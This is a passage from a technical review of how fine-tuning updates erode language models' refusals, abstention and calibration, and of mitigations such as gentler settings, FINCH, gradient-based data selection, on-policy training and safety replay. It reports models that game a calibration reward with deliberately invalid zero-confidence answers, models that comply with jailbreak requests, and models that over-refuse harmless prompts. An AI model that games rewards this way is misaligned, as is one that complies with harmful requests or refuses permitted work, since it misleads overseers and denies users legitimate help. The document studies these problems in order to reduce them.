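A logarithmic penalty also encourages accurate confidence, but it can make an honest attempt score worse than a deliberately wrong answer. At p = 0.3, an attempt with accurately reported confidence scores 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. On a toy prediction task, Damani and colleagues found that a model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, and its calibration error and accuracy were both zero. With the Brier penalty, accuracy was 34.4% and the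 calibration error was 0.02. A team that rewards calibration therefore also has to keep checking accuracy.

Tsvilodub and colleagues instead use a reward that combines a score for the final reply with a penalty for continuing to reason once the model has established whether any information is missing. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, this improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. The models remained about as good at answering. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so the extra abstention training may explain part of the gain.

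### Teaching facts the model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning can encourage guessing even though it uses no reward. Suppose a training example pairs a question about where a place called Benedict is with the answer "Hubbard County", which the model has never learned. To reproduce that answer, the model has to assert something its existing knowledge doesn't support. John Schulman and others suggested that many such examples could teach the model a general habit of making things up.

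In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

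The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and most of the damage came late in training. When Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on unknown facts and stopped early, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had originally known best, but this fell to 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. After 50 passes through well-known facts instead, it correctly answered 98.4%. The damage also spread to kinds of question not in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make answers about who founded a company less accurate.

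Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". Their figures imply these results across all test questions, when half the training facts were unknown:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Length of training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The true answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
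| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, the change reduced wrong answers by about 35 points and right answers by 7. It does not help a team that wants to teach the model the new facts.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the main experiment on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Learning 8,000 unknown facts alongside 8,000 known ones lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points. Training only on known facts caused no such loss. A form of distillation reduced the loss to about 2 points while still letting the model learn the new facts.

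Results from Kaplan and colleagues also cast doubt on the idea that the model learns a habit of asserting. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes. If practice at asserting caused the damage, both kinds should have lowered accuracy on real places by similar amounts. But with a million new facts, the realistic names lowered it by 39 points and the codes by no more than 4. At 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily as the invented names became more like real ones. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar stored facts.

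This explains how a model comes to give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Kaplan and colleagues did not measure abstention, so it is unclear whether the model also becomes more likely to answer questions it could never answer correctly. The model might also have learned to guess only when a name looks like a code.

How new facts are distributed across the training data may matter too. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that models made up more answers when every training example of one type of fact was new, and that this mattered more than the overall share of new facts. For example, every product fact would be new to a model that a company trained on a catalogue of unreleased products.

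### Calibration and facts the model already knows

Pretraining tends to leave a model fairly well calibrated, at least on multiple-choice questions, because it trains the model to match how often each continuation occurs. Such a model still makes errors. Kalai and colleagues estimate that a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once.

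Later training stages generally make calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction tuning and preference training both harm it, even when accuracy rises. Their main evidence is OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, so the size of the loss in current models is mostly unknown. They also report that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when it comes from the user. A calibration test should therefore present answers the same way at every checkpoint.

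Further fine-tuning can increase overconfidence, and familiar material seems to be a major cause. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-8B on multiple-choice science questions. Their six training sets were equal in size and ranged from all unknown facts to all known ones. Calibration got worse as the share of known facts rose, and it suffered somewhat even when only one fact in five was known. The same pattern appeared on questions from two other datasets.

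The usual training loss for a correct answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. If the model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. Raising the probability to 0.99 cuts the loss to 0.01 without making any more answers right. When Wang and colleagues trained a model only on facts it already knew, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. On questions from outside the training dataset, average confidence ended above 85% for both right and wrong answers. When they trained on unknown facts, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than it did with known facts, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.77.

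Training on new facts therefore damages a model's existing knowledge, while training on familiar ones makes it overconfident, so changing the mix may only trade one problem for the other. Wang and colleagues tried removing a quarter of the known examples, which improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another. A more successful method keeps all the examples but penalises high confidence on those the model already knows, identified during training by their low loss. This preserved Llama3-8B's accuracy and cut its calibration error by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. These results apply to the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, not to the confidence it states.

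### Abstention, refusals and repeated updates

Training can weaken refusals while improving abstention. Researchers have measured both at the same checkpoints of Tülu 3. In the 8-billion-parameter model, preference training lowered the average safety score by about six points but raised abstention recall by ten. Reinforcement learning then lowered both slightly. A team that tested only one behaviour would have misjudged how preference training affected the other.

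Targeted changes to the data also suggest that refusal and abstention are partly separate. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the training examples that most affected abstention in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Replacing the responses in 2.5% of the training data with expressions of ignorance increased abstention, and the effects stayed mostly within related behaviours. But refusal and abstention can share training examples. One that the method ranked as helpful for abstention was a refusal to give the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland*. A developer can therefore change abstention fairly selectively, but an ordinary update may be less selective.

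Few studies follow abstention or calibration through more than one update. The Tülu comparison covers three consecutive stages, but each is a different kind of training and happens only once. Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models went through several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and their abstention recall ended well above that of the base models, at 66% compared with 44% for the 8-billion-parameter version. So repeated training doesn't necessarily reduce abstention. But Meta matched its training examples to what the model already knew, which a company adding new facts can't do. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested only the finished models, so we don't know whether abstention recall fell between rounds.

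Results from a single update aren't enough to predict the effect of repeated updates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell by 22 points in one round of reinforcement learning, leaving only 8 points, so a second round could not cause an equally large drop. Calibration error has more room to grow, but nobody can tell from one update whether it would keep growing or level off.

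## Choosing data and training settings that disturb less

Before adding any safety examples or penalties, a team can limit the damage from an update by training more gently, leaving out some training examples, or replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the model's own replies. Anyone who controls the training run can use these methods, because they don't require the original safety data. Most tests of them cover a single update, and few measure refusals, abstention and calibration together.

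### Learning rate and batch size

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, and the batch size sets how many examples' gradients are averaged in each batch. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor choices of these settings cause much of the safety loss that other researchers blame on fine-tuning itself. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions, and varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several batches before each step. Smaller learning rates and larger batches generally preserved refusals better. The best combination cut harmful compliance on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.6%.

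They also compared default and tuned settings on two other models. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests in disguise and harmless requests that resemble them:

| Model | AdvBench, harmful compliance | WildJailbreak, harmful compliance | WildJailbreak, score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 16.0% → 4.6% | 57.5% → 48.9% | 80.5 → 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% → 13.3% | 83.1% → 66.7% | 88.6 → 80.0 |
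| Phi-3-3B | 49.0% → 18.3% | 80.0% → 65.7% | 82.9 → 77.6 |

If the score in the last column is the share of harmless requests the model answered, the tuned models refused more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones on WildJailbreak. Llama's discrimination (d′) hardly changed, from 0.67 to 0.70, while its threshold (c) fell from 0.52 to 0.32. Discrimination rose somewhat in the other two models, but their thresholds fell too. Part of the apparent safety gain therefore comes from the models becoming more cautious.

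The choice of data mattered at least as much as the settings. Llama complied with none of the AdvBench requests after training on ORCA, a set of instructions with detailed explanations as answers, but it complied with 16.0% after training on Dolly and 18.5% after Alpaca.

Gentler training can also preserve old behaviour by teaching less. Kim and colleagues measured usefulness with MT-Bench, a general test of chat quality that doesn't measure whether a model has learned a particular new skill. Where researchers did test the new skill, small learning rates did worse. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors. Ordinary training raised its accuracy on questions about them from 53.5% to 83.5%, but a small learning rate raised it to only 65.8%. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues,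 2025) found the same trade-off, and more passes through the data did not close the gap.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* gives another reason to doubt that a learning-rate schedule can remove the trade-off. It studies models that misbehave broadly after training on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code. In one model and one domain, none of 29 schedules gave better broad alignment at an equal or lower training loss, though harmful data may behave differently from ordinary data.

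Poor settings therefore explain part of the damage in some experiments, though not all of it. A team should rule them out before trying anything more elaborate.

Kim and colleagues also propose averaging the weights during training:

average after step t = η × (average after step t−1) + (1 − η) × (weights at step t)

With η at 0.25, Llama's harmful compliance after fine-tuning on Dolly fell to 2.7% on AdvBench and 37.3% on WildJailbreak, with almost no loss on harmless requests. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the average retaining the original model. The formula doesn't support that explanation, because after ten steps the original weights make up less than a millionth of the average. If training instead continues from the averaged weights, the only effect is to make each step a quarter shorter. The results justify a trial, but it is unclear why the method works.

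### Slowing down when the loss is high

Prashant and colleagues offer a way to train gently without learning less. Their method, FINCH, changes the learning rate during training according to the current loss on the new examples. It rests on a bound on how much one step can damage old behaviour:

rise in old-task loss at step i ≤ C₁ηᵢ√Lᵢ + C₂ηᵢ²Lᵢ

Here ηᵢ is the learning rate, Lᵢ is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The argument has three steps:

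1. A change in the weights can alter the log-probability of an old reply only by an amount that depends on the size of the change, which is the learning rate times the length of the gradient.
2. The gradient's length depends on the gap between the model's predictions and the new targets.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that gap to a multiple of the square root of the loss.

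With a constant learning rate, the bound is loosest early in training, when the loss is high. FINCH keeps the bound's main term constant by dividing a base learning rate by the square root of the loss. The learning rate is therefore half the base rate at a loss of 4 and double the base rate at a loss of 0.25. In practice, FINCH uses a moving average of the loss and caps the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Standard schedules do nearly the opposite, reaching their highest rate soon after the start and then lowering it.

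These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the invented authors, with changes in points from the original model:

| Method | New-task accuracy | Four general tests, average | TruthfulQA | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.5% | −9.6 | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | −2.6 | +9.1 |
| Ignoring the hardest tokens | 53.8% | +0.6 | −0.7 | +1.9 |

With FINCH, the model learned as much as with ordinary training and forgot far less. Ignoring the hardest tokens reduced forgetting further, but the model learned almost nothing because the unfamiliar names and facts were the hard tokens. Across two models and three tasks (the authors, chemistry and instructions in Galician), FINCH cut the total drop in general test scores from 61.9 points to 3.9. In that total, gains on some tests can offset losses on others.

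FINCH only partly preserved calibration. It removed about 38% of the rise in the Brier score, which here compares the model's stated confidence with its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. That figure may overstate the benefit for calibration, because FINCH also kept TruthfulQA accuracy 11 points higher than ordinary training did, and higher accuracy can improve the Brier score by itself.

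Prashant and colleagues tested truthfulness, the detection of made-up answers and calibration, but not refusals or abstention. In principle, the bound covers any behaviour the model had before the update, including refusals. But it is only an upper limit with unknown constants, and its proof assumes a simpler optimiser than the one the researchers used. The bound also grows with the number of steps, so it allows five times as much damage after five updates of equal length as after one.

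### Choosing examples by their gradients

A team can also leave out the examples that disturb the model most. The gradient of a single example shows how that example would change the weights, and its length, or norm, shows how strongly. Bach and colleagues select examples from each batch as follows:

1. Compute the loss on every example and drop those more than one standard deviation from the mean. This removes examples the model already knows as well as extreme outliers, and leaves about 68%.
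2. Compute the gradient norm of each remaining example.
3. Find the median norm, and train on the examples closest to it until they make up 20% of the original batch.

From a batch of 100 examples, about 68 would pass the first step and 20 would reach training.

Bach and colleagues tested this on the four-task sequence they had used for ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows average harmful compliance over the four checkpoints:

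| Model | All examples | Random selection | Nearest the median | Smallest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

Random selection also lowered harmful compliance, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from training on less data, but on the Qwen models most of the benefit came from the choice of examples. The method also worked on HarmBench, where Llama's harmful compliance was 5.0%, compared with 27.8% for ordinary training and 17.2% for random selection. Llama's average of 18.3% on AdvBench has a standard deviation of 17.3 points, so its worst checkpoint may have been much less safe than this average.

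Average task scores held up well. They rose by about 2 points on Qwen2.5 and 4 on Qwen3 and were unchanged on Llama. But these averages combine learning with forgetting, and the method learned one task poorly. The medical update should raise scores on medical questions, and these are the changes it produced:

| Model | All examples | Random selection | Nearest the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4.0 | +2.8 | +2.0 |
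| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.1 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.9 | +3.1 | +0.4 |

Two of the three models learned almost no medicine, or none, from the selected examples. For a team whose main goal was a better medical model, the update would have failed. The method also increased training time by 51% on one graphics processor, because computing a gradient for each example takes more time than training on fewer examples saves. Bach and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so harmful compliance may have dropped partly because the models refuse more readily.

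They attribute this to elasticity, in which large-gradient examples pull the model back towards its pretrained state. They tried gradient clipping, which shortens long steps but keeps every example. On Qwen2.5, the best clipping setting lowered harmful compliance only from 36.7% to 31.2%, which they take as evidence that the problem lies in the examples and not just in large steps.

The evidence about direction is much weaker. Bach and colleagues subtracted the aligned model's weights from the pretrained model's and measured how closely each example's gradient matched the direction of that difference, using only the 1,000 weights that differed most. In parts of the final layer, the correlation between gradient size and this similarity was between 0.18 and 0.41, so one accounts for at most 17% of the variation in the other. The middle layers showed no relationship. There is also a problem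 with the sign, because training moves weights in the opposite direction to the gradient. Under the paper's definitions, a gradient that points towards the pretrained weights would therefore push the model away from them. The selection method uses only the size of the gradient, so it can work even if the explanation about direction is wrong.

Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, object more generally to judging examples one at a time, because this ignores the overall distribution of the data. They instead select data by matching whole distributions. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* scores individual examples but tracks how the weights drift in dangerous directions during training, whereas Bach and colleagues look only at the current gradient.

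Selecting examples by gradient also helped when the order of tasks was already favourable. With medicine before mathematics, Llama's harmful compliance was 7.8% with random examples and 1.0% with selected ones. Changing the order adds no training time, but a team that receives its data one update at a time may be unable to choose the order.

### Learning from the model's own replies

In supervised fine-tuning, the replies usually come from someone else. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, which means that the current model writes the replies it learns from. Chen and colleagues compared the two on instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The supervised models copied correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. For Llama-3.1-8B, the changes in points were:

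| Trained on | Supervised, new task | Supervised, other tasks | Reinforcement, new task | Reinforcement, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |

Reinforcement learning forgot much less in every case, although it learned less instruction following. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

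*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) explains this by how far training moves the model's replies. Suppose a model gives a correct answer in three wordings, with probabilities of 30%, 9% and 1%, and is wrong the other 60% of the time. Rewarding correctness can raise these three probabilities in proportion, to 75%, 22.5% and 2.5%. Training on a supervised example that uses the third wording might instead push that wording's probability towards 100%. Both models would then always be right, but the second would have changed much more. This change is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between two sets of probabilities. From the new model to the old, it is 0.92 in the first case and 4.61 in the second. The paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards reaches the fully correct solution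 with the smallest such divergence.

They then tested whether divergence predicts forgetting, measuring divergence on prompts from the new task so that no old data was needed. In a small image-recognition network, divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%. In language models with 3 billion parameters, divergence accounted for 71%. When they trained the small network on supervised labels built to minimise divergence, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the replies a model learns from matter more than the algorithm.

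Chen and colleagues agree about the replies but found a weaker link between divergence and loss on other tasks, with a correlation of 0.52. For example, training a small Qwen model on general knowledge produced a divergence of 3.0 and lowered its scores on other tasks by 14.0 points, while training it on instructions produced a divergence of 25.0 and lowered them by only 3.0. A team can use divergence as an early warning when comparing runs on the same data, but not as a limit for every update.

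Chen and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations for why reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. Removing the penalty for departing from the original model mostly left forgetting just as low, and a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare replies within a group also caused little. In supervised training, generating new replies at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting and took less computation than generating them at every step. Using the original model's replies throughout was not enough. In a simulation, however, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

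### Whether smaller drift protects refusals and abstention

Most of this evidence concerns knowledge and skills. Shenfeld and colleagues included TruthfulQA among their old tasks, but no test of refusals or abstention. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but averaged the scores with those from three other tasks, so gains on the other tasks could hide weaker refusals.

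*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) tested refusals more directly. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code left harmfulness essentially unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning raised it. The results drifted only slightly as model size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Consistent with this, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's safety score fell only slightly during reinforcement learning. These results are some evidence that on-policy training protects refusals, at least through one round.

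The same cannot be assumed for abstention, which fell sharply when Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning on mathematics. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* predicts that safety survives if the reward is largely unrelated to whether a reply is unsafe, which may explain why the two behaviours differ. A reward for correct mathematics has little to do with refusing harmful requests, but it directly favours guessing over abstaining, so abstention can fall even when the model drifts little overall.

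### What to try first

The first thing to try is a small sweep of learning rates and batch sizes, keeping the setting that disturbs existing behavior least while still reaching the target on the new task. Each setting requires one training run and one round of testing, which should cover over-refusal. The best setting may change as the model does, so a careful team would repeat at least part of the sweep at each update.

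If the model learns too little with gentle settings, FINCH is the next option, especially for data with many new facts. It uses a loss that training already computes, so the main extra work is tuning the base rate. The team will have to run its own tests of refusals and abstention.

Selecting examples by gradient suits large sets of general instructions, where a team can do without most of the data. It increases training time by about half and may remove examples needed to teach a narrow task. A random selection of the same size is an easy control, and if it protects refusals equally well, the gradients aren't worth computing.

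Reinforcement learning makes sense when a program can check the answers. It requires generating several replies to every prompt (Chen and colleagues used five). The training set should also include some unanswerable problems, with the model rewarded for abstaining on them. For tasks without checkable answers, a team can generate fresh replies before each pass and keep the good ones, but this requires someone to judge the replies.

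These choices may not be enough to keep refusals intact. Even with the examples that had the smallest gradients, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance averaged 13.3% over the four updates, about four times its original 3.2%.

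## Replaying examples of safe behaviour

Gentler training settings and careful selection of examples can reduce the damage from an update, but they leave the training data without any examples of refusals. With replay, the team keeps a buffer of examples of the behaviour it wants to preserve, usually a few hundred, and mixes them into the data for every update. In several experiments this almost eliminated harmful compliance, but it sometimes also made the model refuse most borderline harmless requests. The results depend heavily on whether the buffer stores approved answers or a record of how the earlier model responded.

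### What a buffer stores

In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) trained small image-recognition networks on a series of tasks. They found that mixing old examples into the new data, known as experience replay, beat several more elaborate methods. They kept the old examples in a fixed-size buffer and chose them by reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer, however long the stream is.

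They then stored the network's logits in the buffer instead of the correct label for each image, and called this dark experience replay (DER). Logits are the raw scores the network gives every possible answer before it converts them to probabilities. They carry more information than a label. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits may give a picture of a 2 a fairly high score for 3 as well, which a label wouldn't record.

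A language model's logits are its scores for every possible next token, so the same idea applies to refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado built their buffer before the first update:

1. They took plain harmful requests from WildJailbreak, each with a written refusal, and harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks, each with a helpful answer.
2. They gave these prompts to the original model and kept only the harmful ones it refused and the harmless ones it answered.
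3. They selected 350 harmful and 150 harmless prompts.
4. They ran the original model over the written responses and saved its logits at every position.

They added all 500 examples to the 5,000 task examples in each update and made three passes through the mixture. By the end of three updates, the model had trained on each replay example nine times. The training objective was:

L = task cross-entropy + β × replay cross-entropy + α × squared logit error

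Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, which falls as the model gives the written response a higher probability. The squared logit error is the average squared gap between the current model's logits and the saved ones. Setting β to 1 and α to 0 gives experience replay, which uses only the stored answers. Setting β to 0 and α to 1 gives DER, which uses only the logits. Setting both to 1 gives DER++, which uses both.

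Suppose the original model begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 70% of the time. Training on a stored refusal pushes that share towards 100%, because the replay cross-entropy keeps falling as the share rises. The logit error is zero when the model behaves exactly as before, and it grows if the share moves in either direction. Replaying stored answers can therefore make the model more cautious than the original, while matching logits keeps it close to its old behaviour, including its faults.

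Logits also take far more space than text. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so storing logits for 500 replies of 100 tokens each requires about 6.4 billion numbers, or 13 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The text of the same replies fits in a megabyte. A team can avoid storing logits by running the original model alongside the one in training, but this requires more computation.

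### Stored answers and logits compared

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained models with each signal, both or neither, which separates their effects. These are the results after three updates, averaged over three task orders. Harmful compliance is on HarmBench:

| Model and training | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
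| No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Stored answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Logits | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Stored answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Logits | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

With stored answers, Mistral fulfilled almost none of the harmful requests, down from half, but it also refused two thirds of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts, five times as many as before. With logits, both models stayed close to their original behaviour, so Mistral still fulfilled harmful requests and Llama still refused too many harmless ones. For Llama, the drawback of stored answers appears mainly on XSTest.

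The combined benefit of the two signals is smaller than the sum of their separate benefits. Adding stored answers lowered Mistral's harmful compliance by 68.6 points without other protection, but by only 39.6 points when the logits were already constraining the model.

The replay runs also took about 10% more training steps than the unprotected ones. To check whether this mattered, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the unprotected runs with the same batches and number of steps as the replay runs, but with both replay terms set to zero. Average harmful compliance changed by at most 3.3 points, so the extra steps don't explain the results. The contrast between stored answers and logits also held across three random seeds in one task order, and in a single task order on Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma-2-9B, over-refusal on the hard prompts rose from 79.0% to 91.6% with stored answers and to 82.4% with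 logits.

None of this was visible in the task scores. Mistral's final score on code was between 53.2 and 54.1 with all four kinds of training, up from 9.8 originally, and Llama's was between 52.8 and 53.9. Replay also slightly reduced forgetting of the earlier tasks, to at most 1.2 points on average, compared with up to 2.3 without it. A team that checked only task scores and harmful compliance would have chosen stored answers for Mistral and released a model that refused many ordinary requests.

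Replay also made task order matter much less. With both signals, final harmful compliance across the six orders ranged from 0.8% to 2.1% on Llama and from 6.2% to 8.8% on Mistral. Without replay, the gap on Llama had been more than 30 points.

### Caution or better judgement

The measures d′ and c show how much of the improvement came from greater caution. The calculation is the same as for unprotected updates, with OR-Bench's toxic set as the harmful prompts and its hard set as the harmless ones. The rows for no replay and for both signals average six task orders, and those for a single signal average three:

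| Training | Mistral d′ | Mistral c | Llama d′ | Llama c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.30 | 0.48 | 1.14 | −1.17 |
| No replay | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.73 | 0.30 |
| Stored answers | 1.63 | −1.24 | 1.21 | −1.35 |
| Logits | 1.23 | 0.30 | 1.22 | −1.28 |
| Both | 1.09 | −0.84 | 1.08 | −1.13 |

Stored answers improved Mistral's ability to separate toxic prompts from harmless ones, from 1.30 to 1.63, but shifted its refusal threshold much more. If Mistral had only become more cautious, refusing 98% of the toxic prompts would have meant refusing about 77% of the harmless ones. It refused 66% of the harmless prompts, so some of the gain came from better separation.

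Llama's results are odd because discrimination was highest without any replay. By this estimate, the model trained without replay could have returned to refusing 96% of toxic prompts while refusing only about half of the harmless ones, down from 72% originally. Nobody has tested this estimate by shifting the threshold of these checkpoints. Still, a team whose model already refuses too much shouldn't assume that replaying its old behaviour will give the best result.

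Two features of the experiment may have made stored answers look more extreme than they need to be. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado averaged the replay loss separately from the task loss, so in a batch with 15 task examples and one refusal, the refusal counted as much as all 15 task examples together. They did not test smaller values of β. The buffer also paired plain harmful requests with harmless prompts in an elaborate jailbreak style. A model could partly learn to tell these apart by style, which would lead it to refuse plain questions on sensitive subjects, like most of those in OR-Bench and XSTest.

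Changing the mix in the buffer helped somewhat. Using both signals on Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replaced the 70:30 split between harmful and harmless prompts with an even one, again with 500 examples:

| Task order and buffer | Harmful compliance | XSTest | OR-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, summaries, code, 70:30 | 8.3% | 17.6% | 58.8% |
| Same order, 50:50 | 13.8% | 16.0% | 48.0% |
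| Summaries, code, science, 70:30 | 6.7% | 17.6% | 64.6% |
| Same order, 50:50 | 7.9% | 16.8% | 50.0% |

Over-refusal on the hard prompts fell by 11 and 15 points, while harmful compliance rose by 5.5 and 1.2 points. Mistral still refused about half of the hard prompts, compared with 13% originally. Using harmless prompts that closely match the harmful ones might work better than adding more harmless prompts. Xue and colleagues made such matches by removing the harmful intent from a request, but nobody has tested closely matched prompts in a replay buffer over several updates.

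### The refusal direction is a poor guide

Some teams may hope to monitor refusals through a model's activations instead of testing its replies. A common approach is to subtract the model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, which gives a "refusal direction". Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used cosine similarity to measure how far this direction had turned after three updates. A similarity of 1 means it hasn't turned at all.

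On Mistral, similarity to the original direction was 0.976 with logits, 0.737 without replay and 0.718 with stored answers. The direction had turned about equally far in the last two cases, but harmful compliance was 69.6% without replay and 1.0% with stored answers.

They also removed each checkpoint's own direction from its activations to see how much refusing depended on it. On Llama, this eliminated 69% of refusals in the original model and 71% after replay with logits, but only 6% after replay with stored answers. Training on stored answers evidently produced refusals that this direction doesn't control. The test covered only one layer and 60 prompts, and another direction or layer may account for these refusals.

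### Seven methods after one update

Alssum and colleagues reached a much more favourable view of DER. They safety-trained the Llama-2-7B base model themselves on 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless prompts that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it once, on either school mathematics (GSM8K), film-review sentiment (SST2) or Python code, with ordinary training and with each of six protective methods.

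Three of the six methods used stored safety examples equal to 5% of the task data, which came to 250 for mathematics and sentiment and 500 for code. These methods were DER; A-GEM, a simplified version of gradient episodic memory; and Refresh Learning, which replays stored answers but takes a small, noisy step in the opposite direction before each training step to stop the model memorising the stored examples. The other three were elastic weight consolidation (EWC); learning without forgetting (LwF), which distils from the earlier model on the new task's prompts; and MagMax, which merges weights after training.

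The table gives average harmful compliance on three sets of requests, followed by the score on the new task. Scores for code are on HumanEval, with the stricter HumanEval+ in brackets:

| Method | Mathematics, harmful | Sentiment, harmful | Code, harmful | Mathematics, score | Sentiment, score | Code, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8 | 95.4 | 20.7 (17.7) |
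| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0 | 94.4 | 18.9 (16.5) |
| Refresh | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 22.0 | 87.3 | 20.1 (17.7) |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6 | 95.4 | 20.7 (17.1) |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8 | 92.2 | 8.5 (6.7) |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4 | 94.5 | 18.9 (15.2) |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8 | 90.4 | 14.6 (14.0) |

All three methods that used stored safety examples kept harmful compliance below 2% on every task. DER's small losses on the tasks may be due to chance. It solved only three fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems (18.9% against 20.7%) and 14 fewer of the 500 mathematics problems. Refresh Learning's eight-point loss on sentiment is too large to dismiss as chance.

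DER looks more effective here than on Mistral because the starting models differed. DER reproduces the earlier model's behaviour, and in this experiment that model had just been trained on 10,000 safety examples. DER's buffer came from the same examples. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral fulfilled half of the harmful requests before any update, and DER preserved that behaviour too. Their Llama results fit this explanation, since DER held a safe starting model at 4.9% harmful compliance, compared with 38.3% after unprotected training.

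A team with an unsafe model could therefore train it once on stored answers, check that harmful compliance and over-refusal are both within the specification, and then use DER to keep them there during later updates. Alssum and colleagues in effect tested this sequence for a single update, but nobody has tested it over a long series of updates.

The study measured over-refusal only when 10% of the customer's data was harmful. In that setting, models trained with DER refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless prompts, averaged over XSTest and two OR-Bench sets, while models given ordinary training refused about 1%. The study does not give the starting model's rate, so it is unclear whether DER raised over-refusal or just preserved it.

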